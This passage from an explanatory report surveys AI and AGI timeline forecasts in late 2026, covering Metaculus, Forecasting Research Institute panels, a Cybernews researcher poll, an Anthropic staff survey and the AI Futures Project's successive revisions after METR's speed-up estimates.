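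Both changed their views because of evidence from language models and scaling, and neither gave Go as a main reason. Most of that evidence appeared after Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, MIRI and Brockman had made their case.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now disagree by more than twenty years, even about kinds of AI that need no robots.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Even chance by |
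|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which uses a demanding definition of AGI. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. For the experts, an even chance by 2050 on that assumption is a 40% chance overall, so their unconditional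 even-chance date is later than 2050.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the predicted date for weakly general AI was later in July 2026 than in August 2025, although models improved enormously in between. The question's requirements may explain this. A single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, do well on Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam, and explore all the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and AI companies have little reason to test a new model on an Atari game from 1984, so the predicted date depends partly on when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

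In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, but 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or will arrive within five years. The argument for shorter timelines assumed that few breakthroughs remain, and these respondents seem to accept that without thinking current methods are enough. The sample is small, and nobody knows how well it represents the field.

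People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than people outside. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. More than half of the staff also think that by then AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do at work, while only 5% of American workers think this about their own jobs. The staff see unreleased models and use AI more effectively, but they also chose to work at an AI company and gain if it succeeds. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, because much of the staff's work is programming.

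The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its forecast most often. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By December 2025, the group's new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecast the full automation of programming three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

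In April 2026 Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. The other was that he lowered the time horizon he thought automation would require from three years of work to one, a judgement based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon would be enough, and they began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

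The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

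The forecast depends heavily on one uncertain rate. METR said it would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, which would hardly justify moving a forecast by a year or more. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors in their model. Their reputation would also benefit if *AI 2027* proved accurate, though in 2025 they had been willing to move their dates later.

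In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He thought much of the news confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so forecasters should already have taken it into account. He put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
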